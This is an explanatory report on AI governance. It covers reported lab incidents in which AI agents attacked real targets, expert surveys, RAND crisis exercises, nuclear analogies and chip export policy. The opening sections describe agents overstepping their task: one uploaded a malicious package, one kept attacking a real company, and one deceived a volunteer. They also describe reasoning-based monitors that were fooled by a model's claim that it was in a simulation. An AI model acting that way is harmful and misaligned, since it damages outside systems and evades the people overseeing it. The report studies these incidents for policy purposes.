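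In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic changed its view in September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which concludes that the behaviour was misaligned. According to this assessment, the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

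Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether this explained its behavior, Anthropic changed the evidence it saw and restarted it from various points in the record. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

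Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging in July, but the same model continued the attack in most of the later reruns.

Anthropic has reasons to be lenient when it judges its own product, but its second verdict was harsher than its first, which makes the second more believable. The company also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned tasks in any of the four cases. It also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Payne's study calls for the same caution because it draws many of its conclusions about strategy from about 780,000 words of reasoning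 that the models wrote.

### Was this a loss of control?

Victims of a computer intrusion respond in much the same way at first whether a person or an AI agent directed it. They have to notice the intrusion, shut it down and find out what the intruder took. The threat of retaliation, a usual tool of security policy, can deter a foreign intelligence service, but it will not stop an AI agent that is trying to finish a task, so defenders can only try to make the attack fail.

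The British institute says the risks have shifted, because harm can now come from tests inside a laboratory as well as from people misusing public models. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI case called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

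Others think this framing makes a familiar problem sound exotic. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, who writes for the security vendor Sophos, calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports doubts that the models escaped on their own, since neither company's break-ins would have happened without prompting, and raises the possibility that the disclosures were partly marketing. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what the models did "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

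The sceptics are right that the testers created the conditions. They told the models to hack, removed safeguards and, in two of the three settings, left internet access open. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software of its public product could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But prompting does not explain everything. Nobody told the agent in the British tests to deceive a volunteer, and in some runs agents went beyond the task even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

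The usual definition of loss of control also requires that the operators cannot readily stop the system. The British institute ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, so it could stop the agents once it knew about them. OpenAI's agents had been attacking outsiders for ten days before an alert led the company to investigate, and it could not stop attacks it had not noticed. The incidents fall short of the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, but they show how late operators may start trying to regain control.

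### Who could have acted

The EU's AI Office has the clearest powers over general-purpose models, but those powers took effect only in August 2026, after the break-ins. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says the companies had volunteered documents that the office found insufficient.

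Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some argue its research exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, the law has a large gap, because the most capable models spend months in training and testing before anyone sells them. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

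California's 2025 law on frontier models requires companies to deal with "critical safety incidents." The law covers only models above a computing threshold, so a serious incident could involve a model below that threshold and fall outside the law.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the Californian and European rules, which found that neither set requires companies to report near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that are too small to report individually. The internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in May could easily have counted as a near miss, and a report then would have given a regulator more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

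Most governments have even fewer legal powers to use. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Bans were nearly four times as likely to cover how a system is used as what it can do, so officials usually have to wait for harm before they can enforce them.

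### Detection, reporting and emergency response

The quickest improvements are in the laboratories. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff respond to severe alerts and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. It is also training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible.

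Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. A separate set of monitors, which block dangerous behaviour as it happens, caught such cases reliably. The British institute also plans to watch its tests as they run, and will allow internet access only when someone has justified it. It wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, so that containment does not depend on the model's restraint.

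METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the serious ones in depth to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. The first such investigation was limited. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the investigation did not cover the warning signs of May and June. Anthropic has since given METR an initial eight weeks, with access to its staff and to records from outside the dates of the incidents.

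A company's own procedures will not be enough if an AI system spreads to computers the company does not control. RAND explored this in a role-play about a massive cyberattack that turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. Participants first wanted to know who was responsible, because they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue system. A mild version of this problem arose in the Hugging Face case. For four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were behind it. If the target were more important and relations between states were worse, four days would be long enough for a government to retaliate against the wrong country.

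RAND's participants also wanted specialists who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system and devise countermeasures. Most people with these skills work for private companies, and the government would depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the system was doing. A second priority was backup systems for vital services and secure communications that would keep working during the attack.

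Finally, participants wanted a plan, written before any crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They said that the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. OpenAI can decide which of its employees may stop a test, but if an AI system were running on thousands of computers belonging to hospitals, banks and foreign companies, a government would first have to establish who had the authority to switch them off.

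## How researchers study crises that have not happened

Most of the events that worry researchers in this field have no precedent, so they cannot tally the outcomes of past cases, as they can with coups or bank failures. RAND, for example, had to invent an outbreak of uncontrolled AI agents because no government has ever faced one. Some researchers build mathematical models, such as models of races between developers. More often, they compare AI with an older technology, put officials through a made-up emergency (a tabletop exercise), or ask experts what they expect.

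### Lessons from nuclear history

When researchers compare AI with an older technology, they usually choose nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history, strategy or regulation to give advice about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then found more in the reference lists of those that qualified. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, explicitly examine a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations.

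These rules suit a review of lessons, but they probably exclude any author who studied the nuclear case and concluded that it had nothing to teach. The 43 works therefore show how people use the comparison, but are much weaker evidence of how often it helps. The sample also leaves out anything written only in Russian or Chinese, although Russia and China have long nuclear histories.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. One is the early years of a technology, when a few people can see what is coming. Between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their research secret. In a 2015 study, Katja Grace judged that these efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its heavy security.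 He concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because the key ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind, and little time would remain.

Other works deal with strategy between rival states. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a proposal to deter AI projects with the threat of sabotage. A study by Jeffrey Ding examines American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex technologies were harder to share, because the two sides had to work closely together and each risked exposing sensitive information. A government that wanted to help a rival secure its AI would face the same difficulty.

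The works on international institutions often discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and most that do also stress its limits, including its trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of inspecting software. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that checking an AI treaty could become no harder than nuclear inspections that have succeeded, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments start developing the methods early. But chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation that a detector could pick up, and nuclear technology has no close equivalent to the release of model weights.

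The remaining works study how countries regulate nuclear power at home. Some propose that AI developers, like reactor operators, should have to show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance. Others borrow from nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps the amount it must pay and requires insurance. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. One likely reason is that a government can impose such rules on companies in its own territory without a rival's consent.

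### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The most instructive case in this literature is a failed proposal to give up national control of nuclear technology, which leading scientists and politicians seriously discussed between 1944 and 1951. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt. In 1946 an American committee drew up the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and that June Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work.

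The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should make concessions first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would destroy its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet Union proposed destroying the existing bombs first, but then the United States would have given up its monopoly before it could check whether anyone was building bombs in secret. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

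Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, on growing Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968, when the two superpowers could already destroy each other and both had an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

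Boudreaux and colleagues conclude, in Hatz's summary, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Beijing could see a worldwide freeze on training larger models as locking in an American lead if American companies had the best models when it began. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean and why restraint would benefit them.

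This reading is plausible, but the two agreements differed in more than the balance of power. The treaty required far less of the superpowers, which kept their weapons. By 1968 they also had satellites to watch each other and had lived through the Cuban missile crisis. Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, and the answer would change the advice. If mutual vulnerability was decisive, negotiators may have to wait until the United States and China can each do the other serious harm with AI. If satellites were decisive, governments should now fund better ways to verify an agreement.

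### Is AI too different?

Many critics think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading. They cite familiar differences, such as AI's many civilian uses and the leading role of private companies, as well as the speed of its development. They also point out that people disagree about AI's dangers, whereas it was clear in 1945 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

Hatz accepts that AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons but argues that the comparison is still useful. Researchers can use terms from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, to describe precisely how AI differs. Nuclear history also provides warnings, such as the leaks from the Manhattan Project, and makes radical ideas respectable. Someone who proposes an international monopoly over AI chips can point out that the United States government proposed something just as drastic in 1946.

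On this view, researchers can learn even from a policy that does not transfer. Those who asked why IAEA inspections would work badly for software had to identify what made uranium easy to inspect, which is that it is a physical material bomb-makers need. That led some of them to look for a physical input to AI, and they settled on chips.

The reply is a good defense of using comparisons as a source of ideas, but a weaker defense of using them as evidence. If similarities and differences both yield lessons, no discovery about AI could show that the comparison was a mistake. To judge whether chip inspections would succeed, an official must still find out how easily a country can hide chips, which can't be learned from nuclear history.

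The period of nuclear history most relevant to AI may also keep changing. Hatz notes that early works in the sample often studied the 1940s, when the bomb was new, while recent ones more often study the IAEA and later treaties. AI may develop so fast that the best comparison is out of date by the time a study appears.

### An invented crisis in two hours

Researchers can add to the fixed number of historical cases by inventing crises. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises bring together 10 to 16 people for two hours, with no preparation. A facilitator usually plays the president's national security adviser, and the others may play the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

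Each exercise has two turns. An expert describes the crisis, the group discusses what to do, and then the situation changes, usually for the worse. Note-takers record the discussion. Afterwards, RAND analysts look for the judgements the advice depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans that should already have existed.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a hypothetical crisis. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its own system has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

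Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to judge for itself how far AI had progressed at home and abroad, and to have an established way of working with the companies. When they discussed what was slowing American developers down, they often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

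Much of the participants' advice in the exercises depended on how they defined AGI, because the definition determined how much time they thought they had. An adviser who thinks of AGI as a system that matches people at most tasks might consider a normal round of meetings between departments quick enough, since companies and armies would still need time to put the system to use. One who thinks of AGI as a system that can rapidly make itself far more capable than any human might fear that a month's delay could be fatal. Participants who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

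Participants' recommendations also depended on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended hindering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Everyone faced the same crisis, so much of the disagreement must have come from beliefs participants already held.

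The second RAND report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), covers four runs of the crisis with uncontrolled agents. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks.

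Because these responses conflicted, participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some saw this as civil defence, and others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

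Participants in both scenarios wanted the government to be able to assess AI systems quickly, partly because of how the exercises were designed. RAND withheld the attacker's identity, so participants asked for better ways to identify attackers.

### Why exercises find questions better than answers

In an account credited to him by the centre's newsletter, Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". He adds that each run contributes evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty. The scenario's designers decide that the agents escape or that China starts its programme, so a hundred groups could play the same crisis without learning anything about how likely it is.

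The exercises also cannot easily show what a real government would do. In the four runs by Smith and colleagues, current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats and analysts filled the other 33. One group had nine junior analysts among its 12 members, while another consisted entirely of current and former officials. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. If two groups gave different advice, nobody could tell whether the difference came from experience, wording or chance.

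Participants also spend no real money, so they could ask for backup systems, secure communications and weapons against rogue agents without having to fit them within a budget. A government can learn from their list what people would miss in a crisis, but not what is worth buying.

Exercises are good at exposing gaps that nobody had noticed. For example, participants who tried to shut down only the most dangerous robots and control systems found that they didn't know which machines were in use, which were vulnerable, or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. Many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. Officials can investigate these problems without believing that a robot uprising is likely.

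Events in 2026 provide a rough test of RAND's scenario, which was set in late 2025 or early 2026. No such catastrophe happened, so the scenario was a poor forecast. It still raised good questions, since the difficulty of identifying the attacker did arise in the Hugging Face case.

RAND plans to run the crisis exercise again and may give participants some of the capabilities they asked for, such as rapid identification of the attacker. That would make the exercise more like an experiment, especially if RAND chose at random which groups received them. The exercise would show how a capability changes people's advice, but engineers would still have to find out whether it can be built.

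Repeating an exercise also helps to separate common concerns from one person's preoccupation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Other governments use the method too. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. Researchers can run such exercises far more often with language models than with busy officials, but the results are evidence about how the models behave, rather than how officials would.

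### What 111 security practitioners expect

A survey can reach people who could never spare an afternoon for an exercise, and everyone gets the same questions. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) invited 350 people to answer more than 70 questions about AI and national security, and 111 finished the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

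IST found respondents through professional contacts and asked them to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. It offered each respondent $150 for about 30 to 50 minutes of work. Sixteen answered in an interview, and the rest filled in the survey online. All were based in the United States, 87 percent worked or had worked for the federal government, and 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

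| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is adversarial misuse among the top three AI threats to US national security? | 72% said yes |
| Must humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons? | 96% said yes |
| Should the US seek arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | 61% said yes |
| When will AGI-like systems appear? | Median answer 2032 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median answer 33% |
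| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |

Respondents disagreed widely about the chance of losing control of AI. The median answer was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters at both ends, so the median does not represent most respondents' views. It is also much higher than most of their estimates of catastrophe. Evidently, many respondents either think that AI could escape human control without killing millions of people or understood "outside human control" in a mild sense.

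Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss the incidents of July and August next to the survey results, but the survey closed six days before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The answers therefore cannot show how that announcement affected opinion, and the same people might answer differently today.

IST asked participants how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. According to the report, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit. But only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions, so this headline figure represents about 34 people, less than a third of everyone who took part.

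Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, such as "one to five percent", so the risk they had in mind could have been below their limit. About 25 of the 56, or 45 percent, clearly put the risk above their limit, although one chart in the report is headed as if "most experts" did. The finding still matters because 25 experienced people think their country is running a risk they consider unacceptable, but it does not show that most of the security community agrees.

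Other results come from even smaller groups. IST asked 42 people its detailed questions about nuclear weapons and 25 people those about chemical and biological weapons. In the second group, 13 people (52 percent) said that AI favours attackers over defenders, so the majority would have disappeared if one of them had answered differently.

Self-selection is a larger concern than arithmetic. People who worry about AI are more likely to agree to answer 70 questions about it, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that their sample may contain too many of them. If all 111 respondents answered the question about catastrophe, about 29 gave a probability of 10 percent or more. If everyone else invited had replied with a lower figure, the share giving 10 percent or more would have been 8 percent instead of 26.

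The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey and was IST's partner in the project. In October 2025, the month the project began, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST wrote the questions with outside advisers, and two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting forecasts. The authors take sole responsibility for the analysis. The sponsor's support for a ban is a reason to check the wording of questions about acceptable risk, but it is unlikely to explain the near-unanimous answers about nuclear weapons.

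### Asking the same experts three times

Unlike an ordinary survey, a Delphi study shows participants how the group answered and why, then lets them change their answers. The method dates from the Cold War. Participants answer anonymously, which is meant to stop a famous professor or a forceful speaker from swaying everyone. A second round also helps remove false disagreements, such as when two people have read a definition differently.

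*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to loss of human agency, but experts estimated the severity only of those they said they knew about. The number of people who assessed each risk therefore ranged from 34 to 163.

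For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Someone might give 20 points to "minor", 50 to "substantial", 20 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic". Experts gave one set of answers assuming that governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks (business as usual), and another assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. In the later rounds, experts saw other experts' comments, charts of the group's answers and, in at least some cases, an AI-generated summary of the comments.

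| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic measures, no risk fell below 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

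These figures are alarming partly because they use a broad definition of catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to democracy or privacy. An expert who expects a very expensive wave of cybercrime but no deaths could still give "catastrophic" a high score, so the 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks is not the chance that a million people will die.

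The order of the leading risks is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, and the interval for concentration of power runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent, so another panel could easily have reversed their order. The drop between the two columns does not measure how well safety policies work, because the study described the pragmatic measures in a single sentence and each expert had to imagine what they might be.

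The procedure has its own weaknesses. In later rounds, the survey pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Experts may also move their answers towards the group's because they are tired or doubt themselves. Saeri and colleagues report agreement only where the answers were very close, and did not try to force agreement on the probabilities of harm. This is more careful than a single workshop vote such as the one behind *AI Security Priorities*, though it cannot make up for a lack of evidence.

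Here too, the experts partly selected themselves. The researchers directly invited 826 people, of whom 163 took part, and recruited the other participants through a public form and professional networks. Each expert then chose which risks to assess, and people who have spent years studying bioweapons or misinformation probably consider their subject important. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with a good record. A forecasting tournament produced much lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but these were for disasters that kill 800 million people, so the gap is weak evidence of who is right.

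The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two of its employees are among the paper's 188 authors, many of whom took part as experts. The panel ranked finance, in which the bank has an obvious interest, among the most vulnerable sectors, but two votes among 272 could hardly have produced that result. The data are public, so others can check the result.

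### Where the two surveys can be compared

The 26 percent from the IST survey and the 21 percent from the Delphi study are not directly comparable. The first is a share of people, while the second is an average probability. The questions also differed. IST asked about more than ten million deaths from any AI-related cause before 2050. The Delphi study assessed each risk separately, looked only as far as 2030, and counted financial losses and political harm.

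Both studies asked people to name their three greatest concerns. IST's respondents most often chose adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, followed by automated disinformation. In the Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by concentration of power, then disinformation and influence. The Delphi percentages are much lower, with 27 percent for weapons and cyberattacks compared with 72 percent for misuse in IST's results, but the Delphi experts chose from 24 narrower categories, so their votes were more spread out.

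The similar order is only mild evidence that worry about deliberate misuse extends beyond Washington, because IST asked specifically about threats to American security and the two groups are not entirely separate. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, lead author of the IST report, is also an author of the Delphi study.

The Delphi forecasts run to September 2030 and can then be compared with events, but one outcome may not show whether they were accurate. If the 18 leading risks were independent and each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all of them would be no more than about 15 percent, so five years without a catastrophe would suggest that the experts had overestimated the risks. Saeri and colleagues caution, however, that the risks are probably linked. If the same few developments would set off all of them, the chance of five years without a catastrophe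 could be close to 80 percent, and the experts could have been right even if none occurred.

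## How the research reaches governments, and whether sponsors shape it

Governments have to make rules before they can learn, in 2030, whether the Delphi experts were right. They rely on the advice they get, which depends on who reaches them and how.

### Routes from a report to a decision

Testimony is the easiest route to trace because witnesses invited by a congressional committee submit written statements and answer questions in public. On 19 September 2023, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on threats from advanced technologies. The hearing record (U.S. Senate, 2023) lists three witnesses, all from think tanks: Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the 2017 Belfer study and was by then at CSIS; Jeff Alstott of RAND; and Dewey Murdick of CSET. Hearing records show what witnesses proposed, but not whether any senator acted on it.

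A commissioned study starts with an advantage, because the client already thinks the question matters and is waiting for the answer. IARPA, for example, requested the Belfer study. But if the client keeps the findings secret, outsiders cannot judge what effect they had.

Researchers also help draft rules. An official who wants companies to report large AI models must decide what size counts as large, and may ask a specialist to suggest a threshold or some wording. This may be researchers' most direct influence, but it leaves little public trace because the finished rule carries only the government's name.

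Governments can also bring in researchers to work for them. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities and nonprofits can lend staff to federal agencies. The home institution typically keeps paying the salary, and the government may reimburse it.

### Jason Matheny's career

Matheny has worked at almost every point along these routes, funding research for the government, producing it and using it in office. He ran IARPA, sat on the National Security Commission on AI and became CSET's founding director. He then led White House policy on technology and national security, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), before becoming RAND's president in July 2022. He still held that post in April 2026 (RAND, 2026).

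The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, that Matheny also used the personnel act to recruit his colleague Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

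Alstott followed a similar path, from IARPA to two White House offices and then to RAND. People with such careers know what an official can use and whom to call, so good research reaches the right officials sooner. The drawback is that the same few people may hire, advise and assess one another.

Most of President Biden's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks after he left office, and some went to AI companies, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*. Think tanks therefore also give specialists somewhere to work until their party returns to power.

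### Fellowships

Few researchers have Matheny's contacts, but fellowships give others a way into government. Open Philanthropy once ran its own programme, which began by supporting 15 people in placements at agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* notes that the programme has since stopped.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service now does similar work. Its founder is Remco Zwetsloot, who wrote the 2018 Oxford syllabus on AI and international security. Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* states that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was making a case to donors, and its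 figure leaves out anyone who quit early. If the figure is even roughly right, though, a placement usually leads to a career in or near government.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists chose a group of AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants to work at the federation on specific policy proposals (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). One fellow wants a presidential order on frontier models, then less than five months old, to include independent assessment and published criteria for deciding which "trusted partners" get early access.

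The Institute for Security and Technology runs a course on AI and nuclear policy for mid-career professionals in national security. Many of them already work in government, so they don't need to be placed there. The course teaches them how the technology works and aims to build a global network of people who can turn developments in AI into policy.

### From research to rule: chip exports

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced controls that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The controls also covered chip-making equipment and supercomputers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the move a landmark in US-China relations. Twenty days later Alan Estevez, the under secretary responsible, discussed the controls at CNAS, a Washington think tank, in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

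CSET had worked on the subject for almost three years. Saif Khan published several reports there on how the United States and its allies could use their hold on the chip supply chain, then joined the National Security Council staff in 2021. In 2022 CSET reported that the Chinese military depended on American technology, and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, for its AI chips. Emily Weinstein, a CSET fellow, proposed a new export control regime to a congressional commission. Buchanan, whom the news site Semafor called "one of the key architects" of the controls, had also come from CSET.

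The public record therefore shows that the ideas came first and that people who had worked on them later held jobs in which they could act on them, but not what the government would have done without them. The United States had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips in 2019 and 2020, and had pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Matheny had left the White House four months before the announcement. The research probably influenced the design of the controls more than the decision to confront China.

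In October 2023, Matheny told a RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He most likely meant the revised rules that the Commerce Department issued that month. "Informed" is a modest claim, which would be true even if a RAND memo was only one of many that officials read.

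In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Under its "AI Diffusion Rule", China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips, and most other countries faced caps. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. The Trump administration revoked the rule in May 2025. The law firm O'Melveny pointed out that this left the 2022 and 2023 restrictions on China in place, a distinction missing from the Washington Examiner's account of Buchanan's work. In December 2025, however, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

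In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft replacement for the diffusion rule. Freifeld (2026) quotes a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected differing views inside the government. On 16 November Commerce tightened the rules. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes an interim rule on sales to third-party data centres. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), exporters will need licences for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to stop Chinese customers from using chips there over the internet.

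Researchers can propose a remedy years before an event prompts a government to adopt it. They had been writing about this remote-access loophole since at least 2023, but a scandal involving Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, seems to have prompted the rule. The Journal described the rule as a sign of the scandal's influence on policy, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) makes the same connection.

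### From research to rule: the 2023 reporting requirements

At the September 2023 hearing, Alstott proposed six actions in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 less than six weeks later, on 30 October. Readers can compare the proposals with the order's text in the Federal Register (2023).

| Alstott's proposal | Biden's order |
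|---|---|
| Owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second; Commerce proposes rules for cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs |
| Developers must keep models trained with more than 10^26 operations secure | Developers above the same threshold report what security they have |
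| Independent assessors examine these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report the results of safety tests |
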